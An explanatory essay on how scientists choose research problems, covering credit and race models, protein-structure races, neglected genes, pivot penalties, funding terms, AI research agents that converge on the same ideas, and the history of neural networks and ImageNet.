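In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) defended the *priority rule*, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the reward and rivals get little or nothing, no matter how close they were. Strevens saw any system of scientific rewards as a way to divide resources among research programmes, and argued that the priority rule is especially good at dividing them efficiently.

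The example of the five teams shows part of the priority rule's appeal. If everyone who solved the popular problem got full credit, each team would expect 30 points no matter how many others joined, and none would leave for an 18-point problem. Under the priority rule, the fifth team leaves. The rule still puts two teams too many on the popular problem, because a team's chance of being first is larger than the amount it adds to the chance that someone solves the problem.

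The priority rule also gives no credit for checking results. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence of the rule makes strong unstated assumptions about whether findings replicate. If many first results are wrong, the second team to reach a result does something useful, and a system that gives that team no credit will have too few people repeating important work.

### Correcting the division with unequal credit

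In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2011) found that a research community can be more productive when some questions get more credit than they seem to deserve and when famous researchers get credit for other people's work, although scientists often complain about both. In their model, researchers choose among projects that differ in importance and difficulty. If the people who succeed at a project share the credit fairly, self-interested researchers may distribute themselves badly among projects, and unequal credit can correct this.

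One way is to change how much credit each problem brings. In the example with five teams, the third team would go elsewhere if the empty problems brought at least 22% more credit than the popular one, even though all the problems are equally important. If they brought more than about 42% extra, the second team would leave too, and the popular problem would have one team too few.

The other way is to favour some researchers. Suppose everyone agrees on a ranking of the teams, and the highest-ranked team that solves the problem gets all the credit. The top team expects 30 points. The second gets credit only if the first fails, so it expects 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 = 21 points, and the third expects 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 100, or about 15. Each team's expected credit now equals the amount it adds for science. The third team therefore prefers the 18-point problem, which is also the better choice for science.

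This is an extreme form of the Matthew effect, and it is unfair because three equally able teams do the same work, yet one expects half as much credit as another. The arrangement also depends on lower-ranked teams having other problems to work on. Rubin and Schneider (2021) point out that when several people make the same discovery, the structure of scientific communities can cause members of marginalised groups to lose out, even if they are just as skilled and nobody is biased against them. This kind of inequality doesn't necessarily move people to the problems where they would add most.

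Fear of being scooped can help too. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a student project on the same model, adds a penalty for researchers' dislike of being scooped. For identical researchers, the best possible total can be up to twice what self-interested choices achieve without the penalty, but less than one and a half times as much with it. In the example above, the third team would leave the popular problem if it minded being scooped about half as much as it would enjoy winning.

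### When a race is worth its cost

In all these examples, another team raises the chance that somebody solves the problem. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, assumed instead that the racers will solve it eventually, so that another team only brings the solution forward. They gave each scientist an amount of *scientific capital*, h, which covers ability, money, staff and connections. A scientist who joins the race pays a fixed cost F to get started, and gives up x units of ordinary work per unit of capital per year. If H is the total capital of everyone in the race, she has a chance h/H of finishing first, and the race lasts d/H years on average, where d is the problem's difficulty. With a prize of V for the winner, she can expect

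(V − x·d) × h/H − F.

Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a race to decode symbols from a cave, with V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob 5 and Carol 4. If Alice and Bob race, Alice expects to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. A race between Alice and Carol would also be stable, because Bob would lose 0.05 by joining, but this loss is so small that they consider the race between Alice and Bob more plausible. In general, they predict that the scientists with the most capital will work on a big problem and the rest will avoid it. Alice and Carol can therefore agree about which problem is most important and still be right to choose different ones.

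Whether Bob's entry is good for society depends on how much an earlier answer is worth. Alice needs six months on average working alone, and the average wait falls to four months if Bob works on the problem too. Suppose society bears the same costs as the scientists and discounts the future at 10% a year. If the solution is worth 20 to society, the same as the prize, Bob's entry adds about 0.2 and costs 4. The solution would have to be worth about 265 to justify his entry. Above about 610, Carol should join too, but she won't, because the prize is still only 20. Too many scientists could easily end up working on an ancient inscription this way, and too few on an epidemic.

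Sharing results can also change who works on a problem. In another example from the paper, Daniela and Elton can publish after the first of two stages. Elton then skips the second stage because his chance of winning it is too small to justify the resources it would take. If they could publish only the complete solution, both would stay to the end. With the paper's figures for difficulty and capital, early publication lengthens the average time to a full solution by about 5%. Bergstrom and colleagues count this as a loss to society, but because the delay is so short, whether it is a loss depends heavily on how one counts the resources Elton would use if he stayed.

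The models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions.

| Model | What another scientist brings | Who gets the credit | How well self-interest divides the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitcher | A better chance of success | Each worker on the winning approach has a share | Often nearly as well as possible |
| Strevens | A better chance of success | The first discoverer | Especially well |
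| Kleinberg and Oren | A better chance of success | Those who succeed, in equal or unequal shares | Badly with equal shares, better with suitable unequal ones |
| Bergstrom and colleagues | An earlier solution | The first discoverer | Too many or too few may join |

Bergstrom and colleagues also note that in many cases no adjustment of credit in Kleinberg and Oren's model produces the best division of researchers among problems, and that the model leaves out time. If somebody will surely solve a problem within a year, the case for joining depends on the value of solving it some months sooner. But when a problem may stay unsolved for decades, an extra team may determine whether it is solved at all.

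Scientists in these models also know roughly who else is working on what and how likely each approach is to succeed. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* drops that assumption and simulates scientists who explore unknown territory. Those who favour what others have already found do worse as a group than those who ignore one another. Polanyi's jigsaw solvers did better by watching one another, but they used what they saw to find the next gap rather than to gather where others had already been.

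### Races to solve protein structures

Testing any of this requires knowing which problems looked valuable beforehand and who was working on them. Hill and Stein were able to measure both in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, as Perutz did for haemoglobin, and deposit the results in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. According to the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, each deposit records when the work took place, including the date the team took its sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces powerful X-rays. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams were working on the same structure at the same time.

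They estimated a protein's *potential* by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using facts a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already existed about it. They measured the quality of the finished work separately, using technical scores such as resolution, which shows how fine a detail the X-ray data can reveal, so a structure could score high on potential and low on quality.

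Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race. Teams finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. This is probably because teams with rivals publish before they have done their best work.

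Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why work on important proteins was of lower quality. Controlling for complexity made little difference. Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups cared less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the result, the quality of their work should have dropped just as much for high-potential proteins, but it dropped less. In a survey experiment across several fields, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

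Other teams later made up most of the lost quality, usually by doing a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. So a third team can do harm by making the first two teams hurry, even if it finishes last.

Races were still fairly uncommon. If an increase of 4 points amounts to 60%, only about one in ten of the high-potential structures was in a race visible in the archive. The data exclude teams that gave up without depositing anything, and they provide little evidence about fields where it is harder to tell whether two groups are working on the same thing.

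Teams that lose a race also lose less credit than the priority rule implies. Hill and Stein measured the loss in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). According to Kellogg Insight (2025), second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. If a runner-up gets 79 points of credit instead of none, the third team in the earlier example expects about 28 points, up from 22. A team's expected credit would never fall below about 24, however many rivals joined, so nobody would leave for the 18-point problem. This calculation overstates the effect, since citations are only part of credit and teams that drop out get nothing. Giving losers more credit is kinder and rewards useful checking, but it does make crowded problems more attractive.

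### AI agents that pick the same projects

Human scientists differ in training, equipment and taste, and these differences lead them to different problems even when they all want the same prize. But copies of one AI model have the same training and often read the same papers.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. They used five idea-generation systems, each with five language models. Each system started from five related papers, and most could search for more, but only among papers available at the time. The systems had instructions to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

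Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far apart ideas in the same area were. The average distance was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. The same was true in every broad field except mathematics, one of twelve. Mixing models increased the distance only a little, to an average of 0.570 between ideas from different models. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers they started from (0.322) than later human papers that cited those papers were (0.410).

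A 7.5% difference is modest, and some of it may reflect style, because language models tend to describe different ideas in similar words. The second comparison may also overstate how varied human ideas are, since a human paper can cite an earlier one for a minor technique and be about something else. Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the strongest. But GPT-5.4's ideas were the most concentrated, so these results give no sign that more capable models produce more varied ideas. The range of topics also shrinks when human scientists adopt AI tools, according to a study that Requarth (2026) discusses in *AI won't fix a broken system*.

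An experiment at Averroes Labs tested crowding more directly by having 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that the agents' choices coincided about as often as if there had been only 60 equally popular projects. With a weighted random draw, the equivalent number rose to about 890. This number can exceed the number of agents because it measures how rarely two choices coincide. If each agent picked independently from 60 equally likely projects, it would have about a 14% chance of being the only one on its project. With 890, the chance would be about 87%.

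To make the draw, the agent divides its field into 5 to 10 options and lists two or three example projects under each. It weights each option by how much promising work the examples suggest, without lowering the weight of options that seem crowded. Then it picks one option with a real random number generator, because models are unreliable at choosing randomly on their own. It repeats these steps within the chosen option until it reaches a single question that a first experiment could test. The random draw is essential, because agents that listed options and then picked their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

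Deliberately accepting a worse project can increase a group's total output. In a hypothetical example, ten copies of a model each choose one of ten projects. One project is worth 10 points and the others are worth 6 each, and a second copy on the same project adds nothing. If every copy picks the best project, they produce 10 points in total. If each picks at random with equal chances, they produce about 42 on average. A coordinator who gave each copy a different project would get all 64. A single agent with no rivals would do better to pick the best project, because a random pick is worth only 6.4 points on average.

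The gain is much smaller if duplicates are useful, as the second team's work was in the first table. Fantl writes that Averroes Labs could not measure what agents lose by taking projects they rate below their favourite. The experiment recorded only which projects the agents chose, so it does not show that the spread-out agents would have discovered more. Fantl recommends the draw only for agents with a free choice within a broad field. If a person has already given an agent a question, the agent should work on that question. People already spread out far more than agents do.

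Getting agents to use the method was harder than writing it. Averroes Labs published it as a letter and placed links to about 50 versions in the search results of about 5,300 agents that were looking for a research direction. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that ran the draw from 4 in 20 to 15 in 16. Agents ignored versions that opened with a command. Many of those searching for general advice skipped the letter and read classics such as Hamming. Ten of 16 OpenAI agents ran the draw when told to look for advice for AI agents, but none of 16 did when told to look for research advice in general.

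## What scientists choose in practice

Suppose ten biologists study one famous gene while an equally important gene goes unstudied. If one of them would do better work and have a better career by switching to the neglected gene, she has chosen badly. But if each of them would lose by switching, all ten have chosen sensibly, even though biologists together learn less than they could. Models of credit and racing predict that this second case can easily arise. Publication records show what scientists have worked on, but rarely how they would have fared had they chosen something else.

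### Known links and new ones

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often biomedical researchers try something new. They used 6.46 million abstracts that the US National Library of Medicine had labelled with at least two chemicals. They linked two chemicals if a paper was labelled with both, and by 2008 their network contained about 181,000 chemicals and 85 million links. A link was a *repeat* if an earlier paper had made it, *new* if both chemicals had appeared before but never together, and a *jump* if either chemical had never appeared before.

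| Kind of link | Share of all links, 1983–2008 | Average citations per paper | Chance of success needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 85.8% | 8.38 | – |
| New | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% as high |
| Jump | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% as high |

The citation averages cover a paper's first three years and class each paper by its boldest link.

The figure of 86% makes scientists look more cautious than they are. A paper with five chemicals contributes ten links, one for each pair. Nine of them may be repeats even if the tenth is new and is the paper's main contribution. Failed projects also don't appear in the data. If 80% of repeat projects and 30% of bolder ones led to a publication, bolder work could make up 14% of what scientists publish but about 30% of what they try.

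Foster and colleagues were more struck by how little the shares changed. There were 22 unexplored links for every known one in 1983 and 188 by 2008, but scientists did not explore more. Foster's team concluded that scientists increasingly prefer established knowledge. That may be wrong, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, and most pairs consist of unrelated chemicals. The number of good problems may have grown much more slowly.

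There is better evidence that scientists choose problems close to work they already know. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists combine only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases into new discoveries, and that they do so faster when the papers reporting those facts were already close together in the citation network. A promising combination may therefore go untried for years because the people who know one half don't read the papers containing the other.

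Bolder papers earn more citations, but probably not enough to make up for the risk of failure. If a repeat project has an 80% chance of publication, a project with a new link needs a 61% chance to earn as many citations on average, and a jump needs 52%. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed so often, but they could not check this because they had no data on failures. Bold projects may also take longer. If a project with a new link takes 50% longer, it needs a 91% chance of publication to earn as many citations per year.

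On this reckoning, a scientist who needs a steady supply of cited papers is right to choose repeat projects. That leaves the question of why anyone takes more risk. Foster and colleagues looked at 241,176 papers by the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, and found more jumps and more new links between closely related chemicals than in the average paper. They thought the most plausible explanation was that scientists occasionally gamble on extraordinary success. This agrees with Weitzman's rule that someone who keeps only the best result should favour large payoffs. However, a sample of prizewinners leaves out scientists who took similar risks and failed.

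In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues asked how efficiently such choices uncover the network as a whole. They found that biomedical scientists mostly explore the neighbourhood of important, central molecules, which slows discovery, especially in mature fields. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), they tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and judged efficiency by measures such as the number of experiments needed to uncover critical new knowledge. In the efficient strategies, experiments became riskier and sought more distant connections as a field aged, whereas real fields became more conservative.

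The best strategy changes as a field ages. Suppose 40 of the 100 possible links around a famous molecule are real, compared with 10% of those elsewhere. At first, an experiment near the famous molecule is the better choice because it has a 40% chance of finding a link. Once scientists know 36 of the 40, someone who picks one of the 100 without regard to earlier work has only a 4% chance of finding a new link and would do better elsewhere.

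A count of new links gives no value to repeating an experiment, although a repeat can expose an error or show more precisely how two molecules interact. The efficient amount of repetition is therefore higher than the count implies. Rzhetsky and colleagues thought the conservative strategies probably serve scientists' careers. If so, choices that make sense for individual scientists are holding back the field. In their model, publishing more failed experiments would help because other scientists would know which links not to try. But a scientist who writes up a failure gets little for it.

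### Why a few genes get most of the study

Genes are a better test of whether choices follow importance, because some signs of a gene's importance don't depend on how many people have studied it. One sign is a link to a disease, found by a genome-wide association study, which searches for such links by comparing variants across the whole genome in many people. Another is that people very rarely carry a broken copy of the gene, which suggests that the body needs it.

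In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to predict how many papers had been published on each of 12,948 human genes, using only 430 measurable features of the genes and the molecules they produce. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64. With just 15 features, it was 0.61. These included how much of a gene's RNA or protein cells contain, how long the gene is, and whether the protein carries an electric charge or repels water.

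Most of these features affect how easy a gene was to study with older methods. Abundant proteins are easier to purify than scarce ones, for example, and two of the genes for haemoglobin were among the first human genes cloned. But the 15 features also include sensitivity to mutation, a sign of importance, so the 0.64 does not measure the effect of convenience alone.

Early convenience seems to have had lasting effects. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 received 49% of the attention in the 2015 literature, about five times as much per gene as the rest. Adding the year of a gene's first report raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.75. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species to the original features raised it to 0.87. Even within families of closely related genes, the gene numbered first, such as AKT1, tends to have more papers than the second, AKT2.

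Scientists favour important genes, but by more than the signs of importance seem to justify. The most-studied genes are about three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show either sign of importance, but they get 13 times as much attention. Cotton-Barratt's rule estimates the value of the next study by dividing importance by the work already done. If importance also differed by a factor of three to five, the next study of one of the most-studied genes would be worth only a quarter to two fifths as much as the next study of one of the least-studied. This estimate is rough, because a gene that shows a sign of importance could be far more than five times as valuable as one that doesn't. The rule also assumes that the genes are equally tractable, which was not true in 1991.

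Stoeger and colleagues found that 27% of human genes had never had a full publication devoted to them. For 83% of those genes, databases already contained information that could help someone plan an experiment. They estimated that at the current pace, scientists would need at least five decades to study every gene sufficiently.

Funding follows much the same pattern. The features of genes, together with the history of research on related genes, predicted how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) divided its money, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73. The disease features alone gave a correlation of 0.43.

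Studying a well-known gene can still be the sensible choice for an individual biologist. Other laboratories have already made the antibodies and worked out the methods, and more people will read the results. Stoeger and colleagues warned that studying little-known genes might not be very informative and could put junior scientists' careers at greater risk. Each new paper on a well-known gene also makes the next one easier to write, so a field can keep studying the same genes long after the original reason for choosing them has gone.

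Some cases do look like poor individual choices. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and turned up often in studies of gene activity. Nobody followed it up until shortly before 2018. Experiments then showed that the gene helps stabilize the junctions between cells. A laboratory that already worked on the disease and had secure funding could probably have discovered this sooner.

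Researchers also drop neglected genes after finding them. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* followed genes through experiments that measure thousands of them at once. Understudied genes often appear among the hits, but researchers shift their focus to famous genes when they summarise and write up their results. The experiment is over by then, so its difficulty can't be the reason, though the difficulty of the next experiment might be. Famous genes are also easier to explain to readers.

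*COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that, even though the disease was new, researchers ignored genes identified by genome-wide data on COVID-19 unless those genes had already received more study than others before the pandemic. The paper could not show how important each gene was for the disease, and researchers had had only a few months to follow up the data.

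### What happens when researchers change topic

Even when a neglected problem is promising, researchers may not gain by moving to it. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied *pivots*, or moves away from earlier work, across millions of papers and patents. They measured the size of a paper's pivot by comparing the journals it cites with those its author had cited before, and called the paper high-impact if it was among the top 5% for citations in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it.

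This could mean that people who pivot choose bad problems, or that they choose good ones but lack the knowledge to solve them. The pandemic helps to separate these explanations, because researchers from many fields turned to COVID-19 in 2020, when nobody doubted its importance. Papers on it tended to be highly cited, but those by researchers who had moved furthest did worse than those by researchers who had moved less. Choosing an unimportant topic can't explain that difference. Lost expertise probably explains much of it, though newcomers may also have picked less useful questions within the topic because they didn't know the field.

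*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline even at admission to doctoral programmes, before applicants have much expertise or reputation to lose, so expertise isn't the whole explanation. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline reduced the penalty by roughly three quarters. Admissions committees may therefore doubt that outsiders will fit in, or may lack a way to judge them.

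The outsiders whom the committees admitted were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations. If the committees had simply been prejudiced, outsiders would have had to be unusually strong to get in, and might be expected to do better than other students. The committees' doubts may therefore have been partly justified, unless outsiders also faced obstacles after enrolling.

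*Become a better you* (2021) reports the opposite pattern. It compared scientists' early and late papers and found that those who had changed direction most had also increased their impact most. Both results can be correct. Scientists whose early papers attracted little attention have more reason to leave their field and more room to improve, so on average they would do better later even if moving didn't help them. Hill and colleagues instead compared papers with others from the same field and year, which is closer to what someone deciding whether to move needs to know.

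A researcher who took the 7.4% and 2.2% at face value would make a very large pivot only for a problem more than three times as promising as the ones she already knows how to work on. The lasting disadvantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because she will learn the new field as she works. But learning a field can be slow, as Brenner's eleven years with the worm showed. A scientist who will be judged on the next three years' work is therefore often right to stay in her field, even when a younger colleague in the neighbouring field would be right to take up the same problem.

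### How much money it takes to change a topic

Funders can try to pay scientists to work on something else. The NIH, for example, sometimes sets aside money for a particular subject and requests applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. His model allowed for scientists considering who else will apply when deciding whether to apply themselves.

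Moving a scientist's direction by one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers called a shift of that size qualitatively small. The figures imply that scientists start with about $330,000 a year. The published abstract doesn't include the estimate, but it still concludes that even a small change takes a substantial amount of money. According to a note by the American Economic Association, scientists respond much more to requests close to the work they are already doing.

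This reluctance may be reasonable. If moving to a new topic makes a researcher's next papers less likely to succeed, the researcher has good reason to ask for compensation. The move may also be temporary. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, reports in a summary of the research that many researchers returned to their main interests when the award ended.

Targeted funding can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. Myers found that the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra expense. In 2018 he had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. A funder may therefore do well to announce a subject and see who applies, if enough good scientists already work on related subjects. If nobody does, the funder will have to pay far more or wait while new people train.

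### Giving scientists room to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work, and recommended that he drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. They thought the DNA he introduced had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. The NIH awarded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. He later said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced strong results in time. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

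Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story but suspect that most scientists in Capecchi's position would have taken the advice. To find out whether funding terms affect scientists' choices, they studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity. HHMI typically appoints people for five years, lets them change projects freely and usually renews them at least once. If it doesn't renew them, it funds them for two more years. An ordinary NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

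HHMI does seem to tolerate early failure. It dropped 15.5% of investigators at their first review and 28% of the rest at their second. Achievements in the previous term made renewal significantly more likely only at the second review.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 69 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed. HHMI funding was associated with 39% more papers overall, 55% more papers in the most cited 5%, and 96% more in the most cited 1%. The gap opened only four or five years after appointment, by which time many three-year grants would have come up for renewal.

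HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took this as evidence of riskier choices, because a programme that merely picked rising stars should not produce more failures. But the investigators published 39% more papers overall, so the share of flops may hardly have changed. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different statistical methods. A similarly rough calculation suggests that the share of papers in the top 1% rose by about 40%.

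The subjects of the papers are better evidence that the scientists chose differently, because extra money could have paid for more papers but would not by itself have led scientists to change subjects. After their appointment, HHMI investigators used newer keywords than the prizewinners, and their keywords overlapped about 10% less with those of their own earlier papers. A wider range of journals cited their papers.

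HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so its judges may have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. The investigators also produced no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. According to the blog Nintil, the effect is so large that it may be too good to be true, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear whether the programme could expand beyond a small elite. If even part of the effect is real, many scientists on ordinary grants can see riskier problems worth working on but avoid them because they would lose their funding if they failed, so advice to be bolder would do little for them.

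### When scientists adopt AI

New tools can change which problems scientists choose without any funder paying for the change. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But where scientists adopted AI, the range of topics they studied shrank by 4.6%, and work with AI moved towards the areas with the most data.

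The threefold difference is probably much larger than the benefit of the tools, because scientists with more money, larger groups and better technical training are more likely to adopt AI early and would have published more than others even without it. But even a fraction of that difference would be a good reason for a scientist to use AI and to prefer problems where it applies. Problems with abundant data have become more tractable, so they deserve higher priority.

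The narrowing is small, and some of it may be worthwhile. If AI makes a group of important problems much easier, more scientists should work on them for a while. The narrowing becomes harmful if the problems with plenty of data are mostly those that earlier scientists found convenient, as with the famous genes. An AI system trained on the existing literature has far more material on a gene with thousands of papers than on one with none. A biologist who picks a well-studied gene for this reason may be making a sensible choice for her next paper, but she also gives the next biologist more reason to do the same.

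## How machine-learning researchers have chosen problems

Publication records show that biologists mostly stay with familiar topics, but reveal little about why they chose their problems. Several machine-learning researchers have written down their reasons. Schulman distinguishes two ways of choosing. *Idea-driven* researchers follow part of the literature. They read a paper that shows how to do X, think of a way to do X better, and test it. *Goal-driven* researchers pick something no AI system can yet do, such as making a simulated humanoid robot run, and work on whatever stands in the way.

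Schulman recommends the goal-driven approach to most people, largely because starting from the literature carries a high risk of duplicating someone else's work. Researchers read the same papers and get similar ideas from them. A specific goal leads to questions that nobody else is asking. He also finds that a goal keeps him motivated through setbacks and lets a team divide up the work, whereas idea-driven research suits one or two people.

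Schulman's evidence is his own doctorate. He spent the first half trying to get robots to tie knots in rope, as part of a larger goal his supervisor, Pieter Abbeel, had set for the laboratory. The most influential result was a method for planning a robot's movements, which he developed only because tying knots required it. In the second half, he wanted a simulated robot to learn to run by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with rewards. DeepMind then showed that its program DQN could learn to play Atari video games with a method called Q-learning, and many researchers rushed to improve Q-learning on Atari. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and decided it didn't suit running, so he kept working on a different family of methods, which led to his best-known algorithms, including PPO.

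Schulman developed PPO while trying to make a robot run, but it became important because OpenAI used it in 2022 to train language models to follow instructions, with people's ratings as the reward. He had made this reuse possible by refusing any solution that relied on special knowledge about robots. He warns that people can take a goal too literally and reach it in a way that teaches the field nothing. Someone who had made the robot run with hand-written rules would have met the goal without inventing PPO, so Schulman's insistence on general methods may have mattered as much as the goal.

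Jason Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, passes on a friend's advice to work on a popular topic and do it better than everyone else, or to find the next popular topic. The first option is safer but takes very hard work. Wei switched from AI for medical images to language when he saw that he was getting little traction. He thinks most researchers, himself included, should spend more time choosing, because a narrow topic with little room for improvement limits what even excellent work can achieve. Carlini chooses less systematically. When he needs a new project, he skims his file of ideas and takes whichever seems most interesting, exciting or important that day.

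All three are successful, and none compares his way of choosing problems with anyone else's. The history of a few large choices better shows what people knew at the time.

### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. It learns by adjusting the strengths, or *weights*, of the connections. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, which had one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that such machines cannot learn some simple tasks.

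The best-known example is a unit with two inputs that should fire when exactly one of them is on. The unit fires if the weights of the active inputs add up to more than a threshold t. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight has to be greater than t. The two weights together are then greater than t, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

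A network with an extra layer between input and output can do the task, but in 1969 researchers had no practical way to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be fruitless. Most researchers turned to programs that follow explicit rules. By Hamming's standard they were right, since they had no workable approach to training multilayer networks.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams gave researchers a way to attack the problem by popularising *backpropagation*, which works out how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs soon trained networks to read handwritten digits. But most researchers left neural networks again in the 1990s, many of them for the *support vector machine*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Corinna Cortes had developed at Bell Labs. Unlike neural networks,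 support vector machines had a training method that always found the best solution for the chosen settings and a mathematical theory that explained why they worked.

Test results gave little reason to prefer either neural networks or support vector machines. On a standard test of handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998, the best neural network got 0.7% of the digits wrong and the best support vector machine got 0.8% wrong. Specialists disagreed about the future of neural networks. In 1995 Vapnik bet his colleague Larry Jackel a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of the day. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks work so well, and both men lost their bets.

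Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among the few who kept working on neural networks. Hinton argued that the brain learns by changing the strengths of its connections, so some method of this kind must work. This is a good reason to believe a solution exists, but it doesn't help predict whether finding one will take five years or fifty.

### How ImageNet turned an old method into an attack

In the mid-2000s most computer vision researchers were trying to write better algorithms, but Fei-Fei Li thought that a shortage of data was holding the field back. A leading test of object recognition had 20 categories, while the psychologist Irving Biederman had estimated that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. Li wanted a collection of labelled photographs on that scale.

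Colleagues warned Li that the project was too far ahead of the field and would not help her get tenure. It was also barely feasible at first, because students would have needed decades to sort the pictures by hand. Then a graduate student told her about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Li's team published the first version of the dataset, ImageNet, in 2009, with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. From 2010 the team also ran a yearly contest, in which programs learned from 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each new image, and its answer counted as an error if none was right.

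The best programs in the ImageNet competition had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network and got 15.3%, while the runner-up got 26.2%. Their network had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known network of 1998. It combined many small improvements, and Schulman points out that it had no radically new component. He uses it to argue that incremental work is most valuable when it serves a larger goal.

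The larger network needed far more computing power, which came from graphics processors, chips designed for video games. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, and graphics processors can do many multiplications at once. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released software that made it much easier to use its graphics processors for other work. Two years later Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that they could train some networks up to 70 times faster on graphics processors. Krizhevsky trained his network in about six days on two gaming cards, which would have taken more than a year at a seventieth of the speed.

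Hinton later listed four problems with neural-network research in the 1980s: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen poor starting weights and the wrong formula for each unit's output. Researchers could fix the last two themselves, but for data and computing power they depended largely on Li's ImageNet and on graphics processors developed for video games.

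### Good judgement or a lucky ticket

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Most of their basic parts existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers had to wait some twenty years for suitable chips. She suspects that other good ideas are failing now because chip makers increasingly design for the kind of network that has already succeeded.

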